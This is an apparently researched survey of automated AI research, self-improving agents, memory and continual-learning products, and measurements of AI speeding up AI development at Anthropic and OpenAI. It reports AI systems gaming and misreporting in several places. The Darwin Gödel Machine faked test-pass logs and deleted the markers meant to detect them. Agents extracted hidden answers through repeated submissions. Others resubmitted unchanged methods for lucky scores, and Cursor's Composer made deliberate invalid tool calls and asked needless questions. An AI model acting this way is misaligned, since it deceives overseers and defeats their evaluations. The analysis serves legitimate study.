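AlphaEvolve improves other programs while its own search procedure stays fixed. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had coding agents edit their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so they tested each change instead.

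The first agent was deliberately simple. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could only execute commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The system then tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

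Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped. Two ancestors of the final best agent scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only the latest version did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in existing software, compared with 20% for the original agent. The underlying model, Claude, had not changed. Many of the improvements were ones a human programmer might have made, such as letting the agent view part of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and asking a model to choose the best. The gain therefore partly reflects how poorly the original harness used Claude.

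The changes also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23% and 33%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-editing mattered by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Performance improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is direct evidence that the better agents were also better at making improvements. The result may depend on the task, because editing an agent's code is programming, the same skill the test selected for. An agent selected for writing good legal advice would not have this advantage in editing code.

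The best agent only matched the leading open-source agents designed by people, and it could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Later systems relax that restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites one, Hyperagents, that can change the procedure it uses to make modifications.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, which applies a similar loop to training a small language model. An agent edits the training code, runs a short experiment with a fixed time limit, and keeps the edit if the result improves. According to Kahn's *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

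Those changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The larger model was a version of nanochat, which Karpathy had written the previous autumn with little help from agents.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older set of methods for automatically tuning a model's design and settings. He replied that earlier systems were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code, learn from previous experiments or look things up online. These differences are real, but Kahn's account includes no test of autoresearch against a good AutoML system with the same amount of compute, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the language model's ideas improve on a plain search.

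Autoresearch does not improve the agent that runs it. Karpathy expects every frontier laboratory to use the approach, with many agents tuning small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones. He called this "just engineering", though he noted that frontier training code is far more complex than his 630 lines. Another difficulty is that some changes help small models but not large ones.

### AIDE²

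In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the company Weco AI tried to improve the research agent itself. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on problems such as training a model or writing a fast algorithm, and submits its best solution once it has used up a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code.

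The inner agent receives a public score for each solution it tries. The outer loop grades the agent on private data, averages the results over all the problems, and accepts a rewrite of the agent only if its average beats the best so far. Every version has the same budget, so a higher grade has to come from using the money better.

Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' version on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting.

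One useful rewrite had the agent divide its effort among five general strategies instead of always refining its current best solution. Another replaced the full history in each prompt with a short summary, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. One change, a rule for ignoring lucky high scores, never affected which solution the agent chose.

The engineers' agent ran the outer loop throughout the main experiment. Each accepted rewrite became the next program to edit, but none of the rewrites did the editing. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which the best agent from the first 50 steps ran the outer loop. They compared it with the engineers' agent in three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The discovered agent got near its final level in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent,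 but the runs varied too much for the team to draw a conclusion.

AIDE² thus found a better research agent, but its results do not show that the better agent speeds up the search for the next one, which is necessary for gains to compound. The Darwin Gödel Machine passed a version of the test for such a speedup, but it started from a very simple agent, which had more room to improve at editing code.

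### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the broader problem of finding training methods that correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed methods and posted their results for one another. With each method, they had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and they could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

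The team scored each method on three to five benchmarks by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half the gap. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 0.64 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.04 on another, the ordinary average is 0.34 but the geometric mean is √(0.64 × 0.04) = 0.16. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

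For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, each taking up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average.

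The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates success. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring method would still appear about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It supports the claim that many quick trials can beat one carefully considered proposal, but it doesn't show that the agents had better ideas.

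A second experiment gives better evidence about ideas. The team started 30 new runs from the human proposals and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores. But the agents relied heavily on published human research. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy built on an established approach by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

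In a third experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same audit, so the result doesn't establish that the model behaved well in general. Still, Sonnet 5 did much of the work of improving a stronger model's behaviour, though it didn't improve that model's capability.

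### Research without a score

All these agents had a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They obtained the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, before either paper was public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it was built for.

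An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors scored one paper 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem themselves. Their research judgement was much worse. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few possible warning signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, a conclusion that reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent.

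The agents also had access to good criticism. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later identified, and the agents' own review never recommended acceptance. They responded mainly by adding caveats, although they needed to redesign the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. But Opus 4.8 agents did much better in Chen and colleagues' study, so a weaker model cannot explain the poor results here. A more likely reason is that the agents had no score to guide them. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development requires open-ended research of this kind.

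Two tests of research judgement point to a similar weakness. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which confident researchers had rated one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the higher-rated proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

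Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models chose many of the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In blinded reviews, experts gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that least resembled any human paper, which suggests that the models' unusual proposals were not good ideas that people had missed.

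### Why the score matters, and how it fails

An automated search can succeed even when most of its ideas are bad, as long as the good ones can be identified quickly. Autoresearch kept about 3% of its changes and AIDE² about 7%. If a person had needed an hour to judge each of Karpathy's 700 experiments, the work would have taken four months instead of two days. Ideas in open-ended research are harder to judge, because evaluating one may take an expert days and experts often disagree.

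A fixed score also limits how much a search can improve a program. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that progress slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. If two versions of a program pass every test, they get the same score, even if one is much better.

Optimisation can also produce programs that score well only because the scoring is flawed. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a kernel apparently 104 times faster than the standard one. The kernel was reading garbage data, but it passed the company's checks until Wafer added a test for consistent output.

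The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes produced a fake log of its code passing tests it had never run, according to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. When the researchers rewarded it for fixing this, some versions removed the markers used to detect fake logs, despite instructions to leave them alone. This gave them a perfect score without solving the problem.

Hiding the answers only partly prevents cheating. In an earlier automated research project at Anthropic, agents submitted predictions to a separate server and received a score. An agent can change one prediction, resubmit, and tell from the new score whether the change was right, so repeated submissions can reveal the hidden answers. Limiting submissions barely reduced cheating until the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully and kept cheating.

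Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because the AI model that monitored for cheating could have missed some cases.

Selecting agents on private data may make them less likely to exploit the measurement. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on writing kernels, a task not used in the selection, and checked whether apparent speedups persisted in real training code. The original agent had exploited the measurement in 55% of cases, compared with 32% for the final version. The engineers' agent did so in 39%, but that is only three more of the 38 cases than the final version.

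Errors may go unnoticed where no reliable score exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could convince both people and AI reviewers and still be wrong, leaving developers falsely confident that a model is safe.

AI has produced new ideas in mathematics, where checks are most reliable. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. Google DeepMind reports that on more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it 20% of the time. So the failures on open-ended questions probably do not come from a general inability to invent. A multiplication method, once verified, works for every pair of matrices it covers. Training methods are harder to check, because testing one at full scale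 can take an entire frontier training run. AI is therefore most likely to find better training methods where small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones.

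## Deployed products that learn from use

AI companies have two ways to improve a product based on how people have used it. They can save notes that the model reads in later conversations, or retrain the model often on what users accept and reject. Notes usually belong to one person or team. Only retraining changes the model's parameters, and so far every user gets the same retrained model.

### Notes about the user

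During or after a conversation, a model writes notes on things that may matter later, and the software around it stores them. When the user starts a new conversation, the software puts relevant notes into the context window, where the model reads them like any other text.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts, which it saved mainly when a user asked it to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past conversations and writes notes without being asked. The June 2026 version, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, also revises old notes. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

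In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT's success rate for recalling facts about a user rose from 41.5% with the 2024 memory system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The score for following preferences, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. The score on questions where the passage of time changes the right answer rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year. If OpenAI tested each memory system with the model available at the time, better models account for some of the gains. All three tests measure how well ChatGPT uses stored information, not whether it plans a better trip after planning ten others, which is closer to the improvement Patel wanted from his podcast tools.

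Claude writes short files on separate topics as a conversation goes on. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists what they cover, including the user's job, projects, colleagues, coding style and preferred way of communicating. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, can use the same files. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user explains once how a team defines its metrics, and Cowork applies the definitions in every later quarterly review.

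Google's Gemini saves key details and preferences from past chats by default, as The Decoder's *Google has launched a user-focused memory function for Gemini* reports. Since January 2026, US users have also been able to connect it to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, according to Woodward's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026). For each request, Gemini determines whether any of this material would help, and Google calls the material Gemini adds "additional context".

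The companies' own descriptions therefore show that these assistants look things up. Users could not tell this from the answers alone, because a model that had learned which camera someone owns would recommend the same flash as a model that had just read it in a file. Wide use of memory is weak evidence that people value it, since it is on by default for individual users of Claude and Gemini.

### Notes within a long task

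An agent working for hours can fill its context window before it finishes. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the session so far and continues from the summary. Another is to clear old tool results, such as the contents of files the agent has opened. tianpan.co's *Context Engineering* (2026) explains that the software replaces each old result with a short placeholder but keeps a record of the agent's request. The agent can open a file again if it needs to, so little is lost. Developers have to exempt results that the agent cannot easily fetch again, such as its record of progress on the task.

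In Anthropic's internal test of agents doing complex searches, clearing old results improved performance by 29%, and adding a memory tool raised the gain to 39%. Most of the gain came from clearing old results, and the memory tool improved performance by about 8% over clearing alone (from 129 to 139, if the original agent scored 100).

In May 2026 Anthropic also extended notes across tasks with a preview of dreaming, a feature that reviews agents' past sessions for repeated mistakes, methods that worked and preferences that a team shares. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, used it to save ways around problems with particular file types and tools. Its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). For a sixfold rise to be possible, the agents must have completed at most about 17% of the tasks before.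 Notes on how to avoid a few recurring obstacles could produce a gain that large, but agents that already succeed most of the time can't improve by as much.

### Whether better notes would be enough

Harvey's result supports the view that notes could provide much of the practical value of continual learning without a new training method. Much of what a new employee has to learn is easy to write down, such as who approves invoices or which client wants letters in German, and a model that keeps notes needs to be told only once. The notes may take a long time to fill the context window. If an agent has a window of a million tokens, keeps half of it free for the current task and adds 2,000 tokens of notes a day, it could work for 250 days before the notes filled the other half. It could work longer if it moved details into files that it opened only when needed. A company can also keep its notes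 when it changes models, whereas if it had trained its own parameters, it would have to train the new model again.

Developers can train models to write better notes by scoring the work they then do with those notes. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used RL to teach its Composer model to summarise its own sessions. Aigazine reports that Composer scored 47.9 on a hard set of programming tasks after this training, compared with 46.7 for ordinary prompted summaries. The gain is small, but it shows that RL can improve a model's note-taking.

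The main objection is that notes record facts better than skill. An editor can write "cut the opening anecdote" but may be unable to explain how to recognise a dull anecdote. Harvey's tips fall somewhere in between, because they are practical know-how that fits into a sentence. The experiments by Harrington and colleagues support the objection, since notes worked well for procedures but badly for patterns too subtle to put into words.

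Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues for moving knowledge into parameters. It notes that the working data for a long context soon take up more memory than the model itself. For the Llama 3 model that Patel discussed, with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each and 320 kilobytes of working data per token, this happens at about 440,000 tokens. Baseten also argues that learning a job is hard because an employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it forever. This argument is less persuasive, because a note preserves a single explicit instruction well. Baseten sells the infrastructure for running many specialised models, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

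OpenAI has offered memory for more than two years, but Yann Dubois, who co-leads a team there whose work includes memory, regards continual learning as one of AI's biggest unsolved problems. This account of his view comes from the introduction to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview from soon after the release of GPT-5.5.

### Cursor's code-completion model

Among publicly known efforts to retrain models on user behaviour, Cursor's has gone furthest. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a large record of what people accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the model on this record.

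They wanted the model to make a suggestion only when the user was reasonably likely to accept it. Suppose the threshold is a 25% chance. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At p = 0.4, the model gains 0.15 on average by showing a suggestion, and at p = 0.1 it loses 0.15. To maximise its reward, it has to learn, in effect, to estimate p. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. GitHub's Copilot had handled the same problem with a separate filter that hid suggestions scoring below 15%, but Cursor wanted to change the model itself.

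Cursor calculates each update from the current model's outputs, so it needs new data whenever the parameters change. It releases each new version to users, collects their responses and trains again, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. This helps users who find bad suggestions distracting, but a model could achieve it just by learning when not to make a suggestion, without getting better at programming.

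Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub found that focusing on it could favour many short, simple suggestions, and its *The road to better completions* describes adding other measures, including how many of the suggested characters stay in the code. In an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user has not pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still reading it.

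### From suggestions to agents

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that developers can simulate a computer for training much more easily than they can simulate a user. Training on real sessions avoids the need to simulate users. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's parameters and runs tests to check that nothing has got much worse. It can release a new version as often as every five hours.

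In a live comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but they were measured on real work. If the two groups differed only in which version of the model they had, the improvement came from changed parameters rather than notes. What the model learned is less clear, because cautious edits also tend to stay in the code.

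At one point, Composer learned to be too cautious. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. Its editing rate would have collapsed if Cursor had not changed the reward. Earlier, Cursor had discarded any example containing an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it expected to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

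Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users who need working code will notice. This is only partly reassuring, because the reward based on user reactions had encouraged Cursor's model to ask too many questions, a problem Cursor caught by monitoring the model's behaviour.

A product can be retrained frequently and still perform well. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 a task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated environments, so it is unknown how much users' feedback contributed to these results.

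Cursor's method learns from pooled data from many users. At 400 million requests a day, a two-hour cycle of the Tab model covers about 33 million requests, so one programmer with unusual habits has almost no influence on the model and may even get a worse one. The Composer team says that its signal is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress, whereas an employee can change after one correction.

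### Why few models learn for one customer

No developer appears to offer a frontier model whose parameters keep changing for each user. Cursor said in March 2026 that it was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. An immediate difficulty would be how little data each customer generates. A customer responsible for one ten-thousandth of the Tab model's traffic would need more than two years to generate as many requests as all users do in two hours. Adapting an existing model should take far less data than that, but the method would have to become much more sample-efficient to follow one person's preferences.

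Products with narrower tasks have fewer difficulties. The German company MVTec sells machine-vision software with a continual-learning feature for adapting to changes on a production line (Automation World, *Deep Learning Software Upgrade*, 2026). Companies also regularly retrain recommendation systems, and Pinterest has tried changing one more directly. *Weight Coding* (Subbian, 2026) reports that an AI agent, rather than a stream of user feedback, chose edits to the parameters of a 147-million-parameter image-search model, testing each edit and building on the ones that helped. In live tests, users saved 8.4% to 10.7% more images from the edited system.

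Baseten's explanation is that continual learning gets harder as a model becomes more general. An update to a general assistant might damage its chemistry or its Spanish, while a model that handles only insurance claims has few other abilities to lose. Composer fits this explanation because it specialises in programming and Cursor can check it with programming tests. But the open-weight model that its developers trained further on law and tax kept nearly all its other abilities, so generality may make continual learning harder without making it impractical.

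Keeping separate parameters adds management work to the cost of storing and serving them. Baseten points out that a company with thousands of models would have to direct each request to the right one, update them without interruption, track versions and restore an old version when an update goes wrong.

Privacy is one reason to store what a product learns in notes rather than train it into the model. A user can read a note, correct it or delete it, but a fact learned in training is spread across many parameters and has no entry to delete. If customers share a model, training on one firm's code could reveal that code to another. Even notes are too sensitive for some customers. Anthropic does not offer memory to organisations with agreements covering American health-privacy law or the public sector. For most business customers, memory was off by default until October 2026, but it is on by default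 in most organisations created since then.

Safety testing is a further obstacle, because developers test a model before release and assume that people will use the same model. Cursor's checks fit into a five-hour cycle because they mainly test for a drop in programming performance. Testing for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour takes more work, and a developer would have to repeat that work for every update or show that small updates could not matter. Composer's growing habit of asking questions was harmless, but a model rewarded for avoiding dissatisfied replies could drift towards flattery in the same way. Notes reduce this problem but do not remove it, because a model tested with an empty memory may behave differently after reading a year of notes about one person.

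## What AI companies measure about AI doing their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models to help develop new ones, and both publish figures on how much of the work AI does. If recursive self-improvement has begun, it should show up at companies like these first. But most of the figures measure activity, such as how much code AI writes, and activity can grow much faster than the resulting models improve.

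### Code written

In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* puts the share in May at 80%, up from less than 5% before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had reported a similar share at OpenAI.

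In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer also contributed about eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. By the third quarter, daily code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level. Yet Anthropic said in August that its research was moving less than twice as fast as it would without AI, as Benzinga (2026) reported.

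Some of the extra code is for work that people would otherwise have skipped. In April, Anthropic shipped more than 800 fixes that cut errors in its programming interface 1,000-fold, and its engineers estimated that the work would have taken people four years. Without AI, the company would probably have made only the most useful fixes, so AI probably saved it less than four years of work.

One of Anthropic's internal tests is closer to research, because each new model has to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Gains that large are possible only if the starting code is inefficient, and engineers have presumably already optimised the code for Anthropic's largest runs. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures, which the company published days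 after filing to go public.

### Work led and tasks finished

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. They may overestimate another model's contribution, or treat a confident project summary as proof of who directed the work. Having people rate a sample of the same projects would help show how large these errors are. The 26% may also be mostly easier projects, which would then account for less than 26% of the progress.

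In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing code to serve models.

An agent's success rate is not the share of time it saves, because someone has to check its work and redo what failed. Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks of three hours each and needs half an hour to check each of the agent's attempts. At a success rate of 23%, the researcher spends 50 hours checking and 231 hours redoing the failed tasks, or 281 hours in total instead of 300. At 46%, the total falls to 212 hours, so doubling the success rate would make this researcher about a third faster. The published rate also depends on which tasks researchers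 hand over, and they may try harder ones as they trust the agents more.

### Why activity can outrun progress

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days, but the other 20 days are unchanged, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could be at most five times faster. In AI research, the part that AI doesn't speed up may be waiting for a training run to finish or deciding what to try next.

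OpenAI's figures show a similar gap. The AI used by its median researcher cost about $600 a day in late August, according to a chart described by Willison (2026), and $2,400 a day at list prices in October. The online commenter Grendel1209 (2026) noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's charts also show a steep rise in code per contributor but almost no recent growth in experiments per researcher.

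The number of experiments is a better measure of research progress than the amount of code. If code output rises sharply while the number of experiments stays flat, coding probably wasn't what limited experiments, and a shortage of chips is the obvious alternative. But researchers could also be running larger or better-chosen experiments, which a count would not show.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

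The fullest outside check on a company's claims is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time researchers to it for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and RL, and forecasts for a future model. They neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

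METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion covers only tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result, so it leaves out the open-ended research at which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly.

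METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

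AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence.

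Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, but other researchers could have judged those interpretations for themselves. Anthropic's McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

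### The twofold threshold

The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause of the increase.

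In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said the effect of AI was below a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

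In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, believes that Anthropic has since crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so the evidence cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.

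Anthropic also had reasons to prefer both high and low estimates. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was about to sell shares while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. Rapid progress could attract investors, but an estimate below two would keep the company under its own threshold.

### Rival readings of the capability trend

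The public part of METR's case relies heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's main analysis found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data give different results.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| METR, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
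| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, a jump and then a new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 times |

The main analysis has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. One of METR's alternative analyses assumes a different distribution of benchmark task difficulty, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The figure is lower when all developers' models are included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

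According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the results for public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos Preview, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. But the newest unreleased models scored too high for a jump alone to explain the data. METR plotted each unreleased model at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it.

A jump could still account for part of the rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump combined with a smaller change in slope also fits quite well. Scores on METR's graph rise by about 29 points a year after the change, compared with an implied 15 or so before it. If 5 of the 29 points came from a one-off jump, the remaining 24 would be only 1.6 times the old rate. This matters for forecasting because a one-off jump would not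 recur the next year.

dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. But the error bars are wide, and the refits use the same few models as METR's analysis. Leaving out the Mythos models gives an even steeper slope for Anthropic's other models, of nearly 35 points a year. dprkay thinks these may have been catching up by learning from Mythos through distillation.

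Another objection is that coding agents may not have caused the speed-up. nostalgebraist credits RL for reasoning instead, and notes that Anthropic's speed-up is visible even in the public ECI. OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, which nobody credited to coding agents because they were not good enough then, so a company's progress can double without their help.

METR also thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, so its account is partly compatible with this. The disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. A further rise in Anthropic's pace would be hard to explain by a single change to RL. A steady pace would fit either account, because growing AI help might only offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

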